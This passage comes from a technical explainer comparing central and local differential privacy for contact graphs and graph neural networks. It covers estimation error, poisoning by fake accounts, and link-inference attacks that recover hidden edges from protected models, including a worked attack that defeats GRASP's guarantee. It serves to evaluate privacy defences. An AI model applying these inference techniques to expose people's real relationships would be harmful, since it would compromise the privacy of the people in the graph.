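| The operator | ε | None | None | None |

Local privacy has the same entry in every row because the operator and the thief see only the noisy reports, and the other three adversaries see only something computed from them. If both phones report on each pair, the budget for the relationship is 2ε in every row.

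Central differential privacy protects only what the server releases through the mechanism. GAP's noisy sums are safe to share at the stated ε, but the exact sums the server computes before adding noise are not. GAP's privacy theorem also doesn't cover a debugging file that contains a few real neighbour lists, or a report that names the ten best-connected users.

An operator can reduce the risk of theft by deleting the true log once it has the noisy graph or the noisy sums. A thief who breaks in afterwards gets only differentially private data, so the "none" in that row becomes "ε". But the log is exposed until it is deleted, and after that the operator cannot correct mistakes or rerun the aggregation with a different encoder. Users also cannot check that every backup is gone.

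### The case for trusting the operator

A trusted operator can protect the same relationship with less noise. Suppose a server without this trust has one randomised report per pair at ε = 1 and has to estimate the sum that GAP uses, the total of a node's neighbours' vectors. It can correct each report for the known flip rate and add up the results. For n people, the error in this estimate has a typical length of 0.96√(n − 1), which is 50 for a graph of Cora's size and 144 for the Facebook graph with 22,470 pages. With a trusted operator, GAP's noise at ε = 1 has a length of 43 for both graphs.

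For Cora the difference is small, and the local estimate allows any number of further rounds with no additional privacy loss. But the local error grows with the square root of the number of people. On Orkut, with three million members, it would be about 1,660, while GAP's noise would be about 52 even with δ reduced to one in a billion.

Some operators also can't avoid knowing the graph. A messaging service has to know where to deliver each message, and a bank has to know who is paying whom. Randomising the contact lists on customers' phones wouldn't hide this information from either of them. The company division in the LinkTeller example likewise records who interacts with whom as part of its normal work. For these operators, the remaining risk is what other people can learn from the model, which central differential privacy limits.

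### The case for trusting nobody with the log

Under central differential privacy, the operator of a contact-tracing app holds the true log of who met whom, so users' privacy depends on the operator's conduct for as long as that log exists. The company could be sold, a court could order it to hand over the data, or an employee could look up a former partner. Under local differential privacy, the operator collects only noisy reports and never holds the true log. Those reports keep the same ε after any of these events, even if the operator later turns dishonest.

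Local privacy still requires some trust in the operator, who usually writes the app that adds the noise and could quietly turn it off in an update. But the app runs on phones, where outside researchers can examine the code and check what it sends, while they can rarely examine a company's servers. Users must also rely on one another, since a friend's unprotected list would reveal the edges they share.

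The larger drawback is that the protection in every row weakens as ε grows. An operator who can't get a useful model from local reports at ε = 1 may raise ε until the model works. If both phones report on each pair at ε = 4, the reports can multiply the odds of an edge by as much as e^8, or about 3,000. In a central system at ε = 1, the output a customer sees can multiply those odds by at most about 2.7, apart from the small δ.

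For the employee who met a journalist, the better system therefore depends on the employer's role. If the employer only buys predictions from the app, a central system at ε = 1 protects the employee much better than a local one at ε = 4, provided nobody steals the log. If the employer runs the app, the central system gives no protection.

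## What local privacy costs in accuracy

Suppose the operator of the contact-tracing app wants only the total number of edges in the log, and the log is the same size as Cora, with 5,278 edges among 2,708 people. At ε = 1, the typical error (the standard deviation) can range from about one edge to about 1,800, depending on who adds the noise and what they add it to.

A trusted server counts the edges and adds Laplace noise once. One edge changes the count by 1, so the noise has scale 1 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4.

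Without a trusted server, each phone can add Laplace noise of scale 1, which has a variance of 2, to its owner's degree before sending it. The noise in the sum of 2,708 degrees has a variance of 5,416. That sum counts every edge twice, so the server halves it to estimate the number of edges. Halving the sum divides the variance by four, to 1,354, which gives a standard deviation of about 37 edges.

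The server can also count edges from randomised neighbour lists, with one phone reporting on each pair. It corrects each answer Y (1 for yes, 0 for no) for the known flip rate:

X = (Y(e^ε + 1) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

At ε = 1, X is 1.58 for a reported yes and −0.58 for a reported no. Its average is 1 for a real edge and 0 otherwise, and its variance is e^ε/(e^ε − 1)², or 0.92. All 3,665,278 pairs contribute this noise, including the 99.86% that have no edge, so the sum of X over all pairs has a standard deviation of √(0.92 × 3,665,278), or about 1,800.

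| Method | Typical error | Share of 5,278 edges | What ε = 1 covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | 1.4 | 0.03% | The whole relationship |
| Noisy degrees from every phone | 37 | 0.7% | One entry in one list; the relationship's budget is 2 |
| Noisy degrees at half the ε | 74 | 1.4% | The whole relationship |
| Randomised response, one report per pair | 1,800 | 35% | The whole relationship |

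The error under central differential privacy stays the same however many people take part. The error from noisy degrees grows with the square root of the number of people, and the error from randomised response grows in proportion to that number. As a share of the true count, the randomised response error depends only on the average degree. It is about 9% for the Facebook graph, where pages average 15 links.

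Noisy degrees are close to the best that any local method can do. *The Power of Interaction in Locally Edge-Private Subgraph Counting* (Chen and Peng, November 2026) proves that the error in an edge count must be at least of order √n/ε, even if the server questions the phones over many rounds. In the hardest case, people are matched in pairs, and edges can exist only within a pair. The edge count is then a sum of secret bits held by different people, and earlier work had shown that local privacy always leaves an error of this size in such a sum.

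### Triangles

Most patterns, including triangles, are harder to count than edges because no single phone sees all of one.

Even a trusted server must add more noise to a triangle count. One edge can complete a triangle with each of the other n − 2 people, so the Laplace noise has scale (n − 2)/ε. For 2,708 people at ε = 1, the standard deviation is about 3,800. With a known limit of d contacts per person, one edge can complete at most d − 1 triangles, so much less noise is enough.

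A local server can take every group of three people, multiply their three corrected answers and add up the products. Eden, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Triangle Counting with Local Edge Differential Privacy*, showed that the variance of this estimate is of order

C₄/ε² + n³/ε⁶,

where C₄ is the number of four-cycles in the graph. A four-cycle is two people with two contacts in common. The number of four-cycles matters because a wrong answer about two people does as much damage as they have common contacts, each of whom could complete a triangle with them. The second term comes from groups of three in which nobody has met anybody and all three answers are noise.

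In a graph as sparse as Cora, the second term dominates, and the error at ε = 1 is about 51,000 triangles. If all 2,708 nodes were connected to one another, the first term would dominate and the error would be about 5 million, but the graph would have 3.3 billion triangles, so the estimate would be off by only 0.15%. The estimates are therefore least useful on sparse graphs, even though the worst cases in the theory are dense ones.

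Eden and colleagues also proved that, for ε below 1/20, no one-round local method can guarantee an error of lower order than n². Their proof uses a reconstruction attack:

1. Take a secret table of n² bits and treat each bit as a possible edge between two groups of people.
2. Run each person's randomising procedure twice, for two different sets of extra contacts, and publish both reports. By composition, the published reports are still differentially private.
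3. Add public nodes to the graph in many different ways, choosing for each person whichever report fits. Each way turns the triangle count into a different question about the secret table.
4. If every count were accurate to well below n², the answers would determine most of the secret bits, which would contradict the privacy guarantee.

The attack requires using the same two reports for every question. In a protocol with several rounds, later reports depend on what other people sent earlier, so nobody can prepare them in advance.

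### What extra rounds gain

A second round does help. Until recently, though, nobody had proved that it could lower the worst-case error in counting any pattern. Chen and Peng did so with a method called Linear Noise Cancellation. For triangles it works as follows:

1. One phone for each pair sends a randomised answer, using half of ε. The server corrects the answers and publishes them.
2. For each of its pairs, the phone subtracts the published value from the true one. It multiplies the difference by the number of triangles that the pair would complete according to the published values.
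3. The phone adds up the results, adds Laplace noise and sends the total. The server adds all the totals to its first estimate.

The phone can make this correction because it can compare its own noisy answers with the true ones. The correction removes any error that comes from a single noisy answer. Errors involving two or three noisy answers remain, but they are equally likely to be positive or negative and largely cancel. The worst-case error falls from order n² to order n^1.5.

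Further rounds cannot improve that exponent. If everyone in the matched pairs from the edge-counting proof is connected to the same large group of public nodes, each secret edge creates about n triangles. An unavoidable error of √n in the number of secret edges then becomes an error of n^1.5 in the number of triangles.

The second round is a poor choice for a graph of Cora's size and sparsity. The noise in the third step has to cover the worst case, in which one entry affects triangles with every other node. By Chen and Peng's formula, the total noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 2.6 million. If every pair of nodes were connected, the second round would roughly halve the one-round error of 5 million. In a graph as sparse as Cora, the one-round error is 51,000, and the second round would make it about fifty times larger.

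Other methods take advantage of sparsity. The table shows how the error grows for triangles at a fixed ε, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| | Any graph | Nobody has more than d contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Central | n | d |
| Local, one round of randomised response | n² | n^1.5 + √n · d^1.5 |
| Local, two rounds | n^1.5 | √n · d^1.5 |
| Local, three rounds | n^1.5 | √n · d |

The two-round method for sparse graphs comes from Imola and colleagues and works much like LDPGraph's triangle count. The three-round method is Chen and Peng's Predict and Correct, which builds a rough public prediction of the graph and then estimates how far it is from the truth. Their lower bound shows that adding rounds cannot reduce the error below √n · d, apart from logarithmic factors.

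The proven error bound for triangles includes the seventh power of log n, which is about 1.9 million for 2,708 people. The real error may be far smaller, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a graph of this size.

The practical evidence is better for paths and trees. Hu, Wang and Dong's *Acyclic Graph Pattern Counting under Local Differential Privacy* (2026) counts paths one edge at a time. In each round, each phone adds up its contacts' noisy counts of shorter paths to get its own count of paths one edge longer. For a pattern with k edges, the error is of order √n · d^k, compared with n^k for randomised response. On real graphs, the error was 46 to 2,600 times smaller than with randomised response.

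### Shuffling the reports

Another way to narrow the gap is to make the reports anonymous. In the shuffle model, an intermediary called a shuffler collects the reports, removes the senders' names, mixes up their order and passes them to the server. The server learns how many people said yes but not which people did, so everyone else's false answers help hide each person's true one.

Suppose an app asks 2,708 people a single yes-or-no question. At ε = 1, a trusted server can count the yeses with an error of 1.4, while randomised response gives an error of 50. With a shuffler, each phone needs to send a false answer only about 2% of the time. The resulting 50 or so false answers give roughly ε = 1, with δ below one in a million, against anyone who sees only the shuffled reports. The error falls to about 7 and stays near 7 as more people join, because about 50 false answers in total are still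 enough.

Friend lists are harder to make anonymous, because a long list can identify its owner even with the name removed. In *Differentially Private Triangle and 4-Cycle Counting in the Shuffle Model* (2022), Imola and colleagues therefore collect single bits from each phone. The server picks two people, and every other phone reports whether its owner has met both. In the four-person log, if the server picks A and D, the true answer is yes for C and no for B. The phones randomise these answers and the shuffler mixes them.

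The server uses the number of yeses to work out how many contacts the two people share. If the two have also met each other, each shared contact forms a triangle with them. Any two shared contacts form a four-cycle with them, whether or not they have met. To count triangles in the whole graph, the server uses pairs chosen so that no person is in more than one, then scales up the result. Each entry in a phone's list then affects only one of that phone's answers. The method takes a single round.

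The gain depends on the honesty of whoever runs the shuffler. In the survey example, a phone that gives a false answer 2% of the time satisfies local differential privacy only at ε = 4. If the shuffler kept the names and sent them to the server, each answer could multiply the odds by about 50 instead of 2.7. A shuffler is easier to trust than an operator with the full log, because it can do little harm unless the people running it collude with the operator or somebody steals its records. But the operator would have to find an independent organisation to run it, and a phone's network address or the time of its report could still identify the sender.

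### Trained models

The accuracy of local and central privacy methods for GNNs cannot be compared directly. Most local methods are tested on Cora, Citeseer, LastFM and a Facebook graph of pages that like each other. *GAP*, the central method based on noisy sums, is tested on other graphs, including one of Facebook friendships and one of Reddit posts. The same ε can also mean different levels of privacy, since the budget for a relationship is 2ε in Blink and usually ε in a central method.

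The Blink experiments by Zhu and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison of local and central collection. They included randomised response with one report per pair, the local equivalent of the central mechanism EdgeRand. Local collection loses no accuracy in this comparison. The experiments also included ordinary randomised response, in which both phones report. Its accuracy was about the same, even though the privacy budget for each relationship was twice as large.

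The test also included a local version of LapGraph, a second central mechanism, in which each phone adds Laplace noise to its own list. The local version beat randomised response at every ε, but Blink generally beat it. The original central version has a better estimate of the number of edges, so it could be somewhat more accurate than the local version was in this test.

| Method | Trust model | Where the tests took place | What ε covers | Accuracy compared with ignoring the graph |
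|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRand, or one randomised report per pair | Either | Cora, Citeseer, LastFM, Facebook pages | Relationship | Often lower |
| LapGraph, adapted for phones | Local | Same four graphs | One list entry | Often lower |
| Blink, hard or hybrid version | Local | Same four graphs | One list entry | About equal for ε up to 3, mostly higher from 4 |
| GAP | Central | Facebook friendships, Reddit and others | One directed edge | Higher |

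Having a trusted operator improves accuracy only slightly if the operator releases a noisy graph, because LapGraph's edges are about as unreliable as EdgeRand's. The improvement is larger when the operator releases totals, as in the edge-counting example, or sums over many neighbours, as in GAP.

The last column of the table provides the most important test. A neural network that uses only the features reveals nothing about the edges, so a private graph is worth collecting only if it leads to a more accurate model than that network. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier methods for protecting edges, including central ones, often failed this test.

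The 2025 results of Xie and colleagues can be used to compare local methods with a network that ignores the graph. At ε = 1, the accuracy of a GCN that used HPGR's graph ranged from 2.5 points below that network's to 0.4 points above it, depending on the dataset. At ε = 3, the range was from 0.3 points below to 3.2 points above. The soft version of Blink did worse than the network on all four graphs at both budgets. Large gains appeared only at ε = 5, where HPGR did 4.6 to 10.9 points better than the network and Blink did 3.0 to 10.2 points better.

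Xu and colleagues, whose 2026 paper introduced HoGS, reran Blink at ε = 3. On each dataset, Blink's accuracy varied by no more than one percentage point across a GCN, GraphSAGE and a GAT. These models treat neighbours very differently, so the similar results suggest that Blink left them almost no edges to use. The paper does not report results for a model without the graph, but the Blink results can be used in their place.

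By this standard, HoGS at ε = 3 with public features gained between 1.0 and 8.6 points with GraphSAGE but lost between 8.0 and 20.2 with a GAT. An operator using a noisy graph at this ε should probably choose a model that can learn to ignore bad neighbours, as GraphSAGE can.

How much the graph can add also depends on the features. If the app knew people's ages and workplaces, a model without the contact log might already find most of those at high risk. Even a noisy log might help if the app knew almost nothing about them. The figures above all come from public graphs with fairly informative features, so they don't show how much the graph would add in a real contact-tracing app.

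### Dishonest users

Local privacy also makes false reports harder to detect, a loss that ε doesn't measure. A server that holds the true log can at least check whether both phones recorded a meeting. Under local privacy, the server can't distinguish a false report from noise, because randomised response can turn any true list into any other.

The noise correction also magnifies lies. Changing one answer from no to yes raises the estimated number of edges by

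(e^ε + 1) / (e^ε − 1).

This is 1.01 at ε = 5, 2.2 at ε = 1 and 20 at ε = 0.1, so a dishonest report does more damage when honest users have more privacy. Noisy degrees are vulnerable too. In the edge-counting example, one phone that falsely reported contact with all 2,707 other people would raise the estimate by about 1,350 edges, or a quarter of the true total, while the honest phones' noise adds an error of only 37. The server could cap each person's count at, say, 100 contacts, which would limit each phone's influence to 50 edges but would undercount anyone with more contacts.

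In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Graphs*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who use fake accounts to distort the results for particular people. In their standard setting, 5% of users are fake, 5% are targets and ε is 4. One of their graphs has 4,039 Facebook users with an average of 44 friends, which gives about 200 fake accounts and 200 targets. If the whole ε is used for the friend lists, the average noisy list has about 115 entries. Even if each fake account claims no more friends than that, together they could add over 100 false friends to each target, more than tripling the average target's apparent number of friends.

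The attacks also distorted estimates of how often a person's friends know each other, and for this measure a higher ε gave little protection. He, Huang and colleagues tried two defences. One looked for the same combinations of contacts in many lists, and the other compared each user's reported degree with the length of their list. Both reduced some of the damage, but neither stopped the attacks. The first could also mistake a real group of friends for fake accounts.

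Extra rounds give dishonest users another chance to send false data. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) considers both one-round and interactive protocols. In the second round, a phone sends a triangle count instead of separate bits. With Linear Noise Cancellation on 2,708 people at ε = 1, the noise in an honest user's count has a standard deviation of about 49,000, so a false report of that size would look normal.

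### Veritas

*Trust-But-Verify* (He, Sun and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defence called Veritas, which uses the fact that two phones report on each relationship. It replaces the yes-or-no entries in the neighbour list with levels from 0 (no connection) to 5 (a highly trusted connection). Each phone reports the true level with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5) and otherwise picks one of the other five at random. The server then looks for accounts that give much more trust than they receive, removes them, and reduces the noise in the remaining graph before training.

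The table shows accuracy with 1% fake users, ε = 5 for each phone's list and ε = 0.1 for its features.

| Model | Defence | Cora | Citeseer | LastFM | Twitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | None | 69.2% | 67.6% | 72.4% | 72.7% |
| GraphSAGE | Veritas | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| GAT | None | 67.4% | 65.1% | 69.6% | 70.1% |
| GAT | Veritas | 71.8% | 70.3% | 75.2% | 75.4% |

Veritas raises accuracy by 4 to 6.5 points over undefended models, partly by removing fake accounts and partly by reducing noise, which the undefended models don't do. A separate test found that removing accounts contributed more. He, Sun and colleagues don't give matching results without an attack, so the table doesn't show how much damage the fake users did or how much of it Veritas repaired. Accuracy fell when they increased the share of fake users or lowered either ε.

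The analysis of Veritas assumes that fake accounts claim the highest trust in everyone they connect to, and that honest users give fake accounts the lowest. An attacker who knew about the defence might behave differently, and honest users sometimes trust a convincing fake. The app would also need a way to measure trust, which a log of nearby phones doesn't provide.

Noise weakens the test even if these assumptions hold. The server averages the difference in trust over everyone who appears to be connected to an account. In a graph of Cora's size at ε = 5, noise makes about 174 unconnected people appear connected. For a fake account with ten real links, this reduces the expected difference from 3.8 levels to 0.2, below the random variation of about 0.25. An account with 50 links would still stand out, with a difference of about 0.9.

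Even this much requires a privacy budget of 10 for each relationship. At ε = 1 per report, only 35% of the reported levels would be correct, and 88% of unconnected pairs would appear to have some connection.

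## What attacks recover from protected models

An operator can check a privacy mechanism by attacking the finished model. Fu and colleagues, who introduced topology leakage, attacked GCNs protected by six central differential privacy methods at ε = 7. EdgeRand, LapGraph, Eclipse and PrivGraph train the model on a noisy or synthetic graph, while LPGNet and GAP add noise to what the GNN computes from the true graph.

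Each target was a group of 100 nodes, and the attacker knew how many edges the group had. The table gives the topology leakage on Cora, where random guessing scores 1.7%.

| Protection | Similarity attack | Trained classifier | Influence attack | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 25.5% | 100% | 83.4% |
| EdgeRand | 25.5% | 25.1% | 96.2% | 74.0% |
| LapGraph | 26.1% | 25.0% | 72.2% | 61.6% |
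| Eclipse | 18.6% | 16.5% | 29.5% | 72.5% |
| LPGNet | 24.7% | 24.2% | 17.1% | 70.1% |
| PrivGraph | 2.9% | 1.9% | 13.4% | 43.9% |
| GAP | 4.6% | 3.9% | 1.5% | 59.5% |

The influence attack recovers almost the whole target from the EdgeRand model but does no better than guessing against GAP. EdgeRand results are similar on Citeseer, LastFM and the dense social network Emory, with the best attack always reaching a leakage of at least 95%. GAP protects less well on LastFM. The influence attack still does no better than guessing there, at 4.3%, but the similarity attack and the classifier reach 14.6% and 16.5%.

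Fu and colleagues conclude that all six methods either leak too much or lose too much accuracy. They compare GAP's 59% accuracy on Cora to random guessing between two classes, which is too harsh because Cora has seven classes and the largest contains only 30% of the papers. A model that ignores the graph would be a better baseline, but they don't report one. Such a model reached 73.7% on Cora in the experiments of Xie and colleagues, possibly with more training labels. If it did about as well in Fu and colleagues' experiments, EdgeRand at ε = 7 would gain almost nothing from the graph while leaking nearly all of the target's edges.

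### Why EdgeRand fails at ε = 7

Fu and colleagues' explanation is that EdgeRand and LapGraph change the model's outputs without changing their order much. An attacker who ranks pairs by similarity or influence would still find the true edges at the top.

A simpler explanation is that EdgeRand changes very little at ε = 7, flipping only about one entry in 1,100. The score for random guessing implies that an average target on Cora has about 160 edges among its 4,950 pairs. Randomisation adds about four false edges and usually removes none of the real ones. An attack that recovered this noisy graph perfectly would therefore recover almost the entire true graph.

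The two explanations make different predictions for smaller ε. If the noise left the ranking intact, leakage would stay high. If the attack recovers the noisy graph, leakage should fall as that graph fills with false edges. In a target of density k, the share of the noisy graph's edges that are real is

r = e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/k).

If an attacker recovers the noisy graph but can't tell which edges are real, they can keep as many edges as the true graph has. The leakage is then r/(2 − r). The table compares this calculation with the highest leakage that Fu and colleagues measured for EdgeRand across the three attacks.

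| ε | Cora: calculated | Cora: measured | Citeseer: calculated | Citeseer: measured | LastFM: calculated | LastFM: measured | Emory: calculated | Emory: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 11% | 4% | 7% | 11% | 10% | 23% | 24% |
| 3 | 25% | 23% | 25% | 29% | 47% | 50% | 69% | 66% |
| 5 | 71% | 71% | 71% | 72% | 87% | 85% | 94% | 93% |
| 7 | 95% | 96% | 95% | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

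The match is close in nearly every case, so the noise disrupts the ranking of the true edges. The attack still extracts the ranking of the noisy graph's edges almost perfectly.

The formula for r is also the limit Swanberg and colleagues derived for guessing independent edges, for an attacker who initially knows only the density. The attack therefore does about as well as the guarantee permits, which matters for choosing ε. Wu, Long and colleagues point out that in a graph with a density of 1%, their theorem keeps an attacker's precision below 2% only if ε is at most 0.69. They suggest that a model with a higher ε might be just as safe in practice, and recommend choosing ε by experiment. Their own attack, LinkTeller, sometimes succeeded against EdgeRand and LapGraph at ε above 5. Fu and colleagues' measurements give even less reason to expect EdgeRand to be safer in practice than the theory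 guarantees, since a strong influence attack nearly reaches the theoretical limit.

The clearest mismatch is on Cora at ε = 1, where a leakage of 10.6% means that about 19% of the predicted edges were real, compared with a limit of 8% for an attacker who knows only the density. The attacker also had the features, which may explain the difference. Fu and colleagues don't report how well an attacker would do with the features alone, so it is unclear how much the model contributed.

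### Smaller budgets

The next table gives the highest leakage from the three attacks on Cora at lower budgets, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

| Protection | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeRand | 10.6% (30.0%) | 22.6% (30.0%) | 71.1% (60.4%) |
| LapGraph | 2.4% (23.8%) | 3.0% (24.4%) | 17.5% (30.3%) |
| Eclipse | 22.7% (71.3%) | 23.9% (72.0%) | 29.1% (72.4%) |
| LPGNet | 10.8% (63.2%) | 22.0% (69.8%) | 22.7% (70.0%) |
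| PrivGraph | 3.0% (42.4%) | 11.0% (42.7%) | 13.2% (43.9%) |
| GAP | 2.8% (52.2%) | 3.3% (54.4%) | 3.8% (57.6%) |

On Cora, EdgeRand's accuracy is the same at ε = 1 and ε = 3 and almost equals the share of papers in the largest class, so the model was probably giving every paper the same label. It became useful only at budgets where the attack also recovered most of the target. Emory is dense enough for a GCN to tolerate more false edges, but leakage still rose with accuracy. Between ε = 1 and ε = 5, accuracy rose from 27% to 84% and leakage rose from 24% to 93%.

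By contrast, Eclipse's leakage on Cora hardly depends on ε. At ε = 1, about 37% of the predicted edges are real, more than four times the limit for an attacker who knows only the density. Eclipse could leak this much without breaking its guarantee, because it keeps the dominant patterns in the adjacency matrix, which can reveal communities, and an edge guarantee permits that. The features may also help the attacker. But an implementation error could produce the same numbers, and the experiments don't separate these possibilities.

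### Randomised response on phones

Phones that send one randomised report per pair would produce the same kind of noisy graph as EdgeRand, so the EdgeRand results apply directly to that form of local collection.

The table extends the calculation to all of Cora and to the budgets at which edge LDP offers meaningful protection. It assumes the attacker can extract everything the reports contain and knows the number of edges but not the features.

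| Reports on each pair | Leakage, group of 100 | Leakage, whole of Cora |
|---|---|---|
| One at ε = 1 | 4% | 0.2% |
| One at ε = 2, or two at ε = 1 | 11% | 0.5% |
| Two at ε = 2 | 48% | 4% |
| One at ε = 7 | 95% | 44% |

At ε = 1 or 2 with one report per pair, even a perfect attack on the model would return mostly false edges. For the group of 100, about 8% of the predicted edges would be real at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 2, rising to nearly two thirds if both phones report at ε = 2. The whole graph is much safer than the group at the same ε because it is more than 20 times sparser, so a much larger share of its predicted edges would be false.

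Fu and colleagues call the problem "topology" inference and argue that protecting single edges doesn't protect the shape of a graph. Their results for EdgeRand are weak evidence for this claim. They used ε = 7 because it gave the best balance between accuracy and privacy across the six methods, but at that value EdgeRand barely protects single edges either. An attacker's odds on one edge can grow by a factor of about 1,100. It is fairer to conclude that no ε they tried for EdgeRand gave both a useful model and a well-hidden graph.

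### Mixing shared and independent noise

Guo and colleagues tested adding noise to the embeddings instead of the graph. Their attacker ranks pairs of people by how similar their embeddings are, and they measured its AUC on eight graphs. On Cora, adding independent noise to each person's embedding barely helped. Their own method, GRASP, draws one additional noise vector, which each person receives with probability p. Everyone else receives independent noise.

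| Standard deviation σ | Attack AUC, independent noise | Model accuracy, independent noise | Attack AUC, GRASP | Model accuracy, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.8% | 87.8% | 95.8% | 87.8% |
| 0.5 | 91.8% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 87.7% |
| 1 | 90.0% | 86.8% | 74.8% | 87.5% |
| 1.5 | 88.7% | 86.7% | 70.3% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 88.6% | 86.6% | 69.2% | 87.3% |

On all eight graphs, GRASP at σ = 2 reduced the AUC for a GCN to between 61% and 69%. The effect of independent noise varied by graph. On Computer, a graph of Amazon products, the AUC was 88.0% both without noise and at σ = 2. On Citeseer, it fell from 98.1% to 75.4%, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 77.5% to 68.1%.

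Independent noise can leave the ranking of pairs intact. Suppose each embedding has 512 numbers, each noise vector has the same magnitude as the embedding it is added to, and the cosine similarity is 0.9 for connected pairs and 0.1 for unconnected ones. The noise halves both similarities on average, to 0.45 and 0.05, with a random error of only about 0.04, so connected pairs still rank above unconnected ones almost every time.

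Shared noise makes embeddings more similar. If both people in a pair receive it, their cosine rises to 0.95 if they are connected and 0.55 if they are not. With p = 0.7, about half of all pairs share their noise. An unconnected pair that shares its noise then outranks a connected pair that does not, which scores 0.45. The attack's AUC falls to 75%, close to what GRASP achieves on Cora at σ = 1.

But an attacker who knows about GRASP can undo this. People who received the shared vector all resemble one another, so the attacker can identify them and use a separate threshold for each kind of pair. In the example, a threshold of 0.75 separates connected from unconnected pairs among those that share noise, and a threshold of 0.25 does the same for the rest, which makes the attack almost perfect again. Guo and colleagues focused on the ordinary similarity attack, which uses one ranking for all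 pairs.

An attacker who ignores the model and compares features gets an AUC of 80.3% on Cora, according to Wu, Fang and colleagues. That is higher than GRASP's 69%, so an attacker who has the features may have little reason to look at the embeddings. The defence is more relevant against an attacker who receives only embeddings.

### Whether GRASP's guarantee holds

Guo and colleagues also offer a proof that GRASP satisfies edge-level differential privacy. The proof uses Rényi differential privacy, a variant that makes Gaussian noise easier to analyse, and gives no value for ε. For one noisy sum, their result converts to the same ε as GAP's formula for a single round. With δ at one in 100,000, the four noise levels in the table correspond to ε = 11.6, 5.3, 3.4 and 2.5. An undirected edge changes two sums, which would raise ε at σ = 2 from 2.5 to 3.6.

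These values require independent noise for every person, and the proof never deals with the shared vector. Let Mᵤ and M_w be the exact embeddings of two people who both receive the shared noise n. The difference between their noisy embeddings is

(Mᵤ + n) − (M_w + n) = Mᵤ − M_w.

This difference contains no noise, so an attacker who knows the whole contact log except for one possible meeting of person u can calculate it with and without the meeting and see which version matches. This works whenever u receives the shared vector, which happens with probability p. When p = 0.7, the guarantee therefore requires a δ of at least about 0.7, which is far too large to be useful.

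GRASP's guarantee still fails even though it rescales each noisy embedding before release, which stops a simple subtraction from cancelling the noise exactly. The same attacker knows the exact embeddings of two other people who share the noise, and needs to find only the two factors by which GRASP rescaled them. In Cora, each embedding has 512 numbers, so the attacker has 512 equations for two unknowns. Solving them reveals the shared noise vector, which lets the attacker test the one uncertain meeting.

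The ε values are also unreliable for the independent noise in these experiments, because the proof assumes that the model sums vectors of length 1 only once. The GCN for Cora has three layers with trained weights, and GRASP adds noise only after the last layer. One edge can change the embeddings of every node within a few steps, by amounts that depend on the weights.

Guo and colleagues report that GAP is vulnerable to their similarity attack, while Fu and colleagues found GAP the strongest of six defences in most settings. These findings are compatible because an attack can rank true edges well above average, and so have a high AUC, even when most of its top-ranked pairs are not true edges.

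### Noise that works without a useful guarantee

Wu, Fang and colleagues found the opposite case, in which an attack fails even though the theory guarantees almost no protection. They trained two-layer GNNs with noise of σ = 1, 2 or 4 in each layer and no limit on the weights, and varied the embedding length from 32 to 8,192 numbers. With more than 1,024 numbers, the similarity attack's AUC on Cora fell below 60%, while the model still classified over 70% of the papers correctly. But the weights had grown so large that the theorem's lower limit on the attacker's error was practically zero.

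Long embeddings probably help because a classifier can rely on the few directions in which the classes differ, whereas a similarity attack compares every number. Suppose an embedding has 4,096 numbers, σ is 4, and the useful signal has length 20. Along its own direction, the signal is five times the standard deviation of the noise. But for two people with identical signals, the expected cosine is only 0.006, with a random error of 0.016. A similarity attack could tell such a pair from an unrelated one only about 61% of the time.

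Someone with the model's weights could do much better by keeping, say, only the seven directions that matter most to the classifier. The expected cosine for the same two people would then be about 0.8. The theorem covers attackers who have the weights, so it is not reassuring here. Wu, Fang and colleagues themselves conclude that resisting the similarity attack is a poor test of whether a model is private.

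On models trained with weight matrices whose norm was about 1, the attack had some success when there was very little noise (σ = 0.01 or 0.05), especially on short embeddings. Longer embeddings reduced both the attack's success and the model's accuracy, because the signal could no longer grow along with the noise.

### Training on a graph with no true edges

Fu and colleagues' own defence, Private Graph Reconstruction (PGR), doesn't rely on noise. It trains the final model on an artificial graph that shares no edges with the true one:

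1. The operator trains an ordinary GNN on the true graph and records its predicted labels.
2. The operator starts a new graph with the same people and no edges, and trains a second GNN on it.
3. For every pair without a true edge, the operator calculates how adding an edge would change the second GNN's error in reproducing those labels. The pair that would reduce the error most gets an edge.
4. The operator updates the second GNN and repeats step 3 until the new graph has a chosen number of edges.

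Only the second model is deployed. On Cora, it was as accurate as the unprotected GCN, and no attack had a leakage above 3.0% on the groups of 100. Accuracy fell by less than 1% in every experiment that measured leakage on these groups. On the denser Emory graph, leakage was 12.5%, not far above the 10.1% for random guessing. Accuracy on Emory stayed about the same even when the artificial graph had only 3% as many edges as the true graph.

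PGR looks much better than any of the six private methods on these tests, but it doesn't limit what an attacker can learn about an individual pair. The influence attack's leakage on Cora was 0.8%, which is lower than random guessing because the artificial graph avoids every true edge. An attacker who knows that the operator used PGR, and finds an edge between the employee and the journalist in the artificial graph, can therefore be certain that the two have not met. This means PGR can't satisfy ε-differential privacy for any finite ε.

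Fu and colleagues tested a stronger attacker that exploits this. It first reconstructs the artificial graph, rules out all of its edges, and then searches the remaining node pairs. Leakage rose by at most 0.4%, because ruling out a few thousand of Cora's 3.67 million pairs barely narrows the search.

An attacker who knows almost the whole log might recover more. The labels in step 1 depend on the true edges, so those edges influence which artificial ones the operator adds. The attacker could run PGR with and without one meeting and compare the results with the published model. Nobody has proved how similar the two sets of results must be. Even the ordinary similarity attack classified 66% of pairs correctly on a balanced sample from Cora, down from 85% without PGR, although part of that success may come from connected papers having similar labels.

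PGR can be combined with a formal guarantee. If the operator first builds a differentially private graph and uses only that graph in every later step, those steps are post-processing, so the result keeps the original ε. Fu and colleagues tested this with several methods, including EdgeRand, and reported less leakage with little further loss of accuracy. A server could do the same with randomised reports from phones. PGR would then add protection against customers, and the randomisation would still limit what the server itself could learn.

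### Training a model to forget its edges

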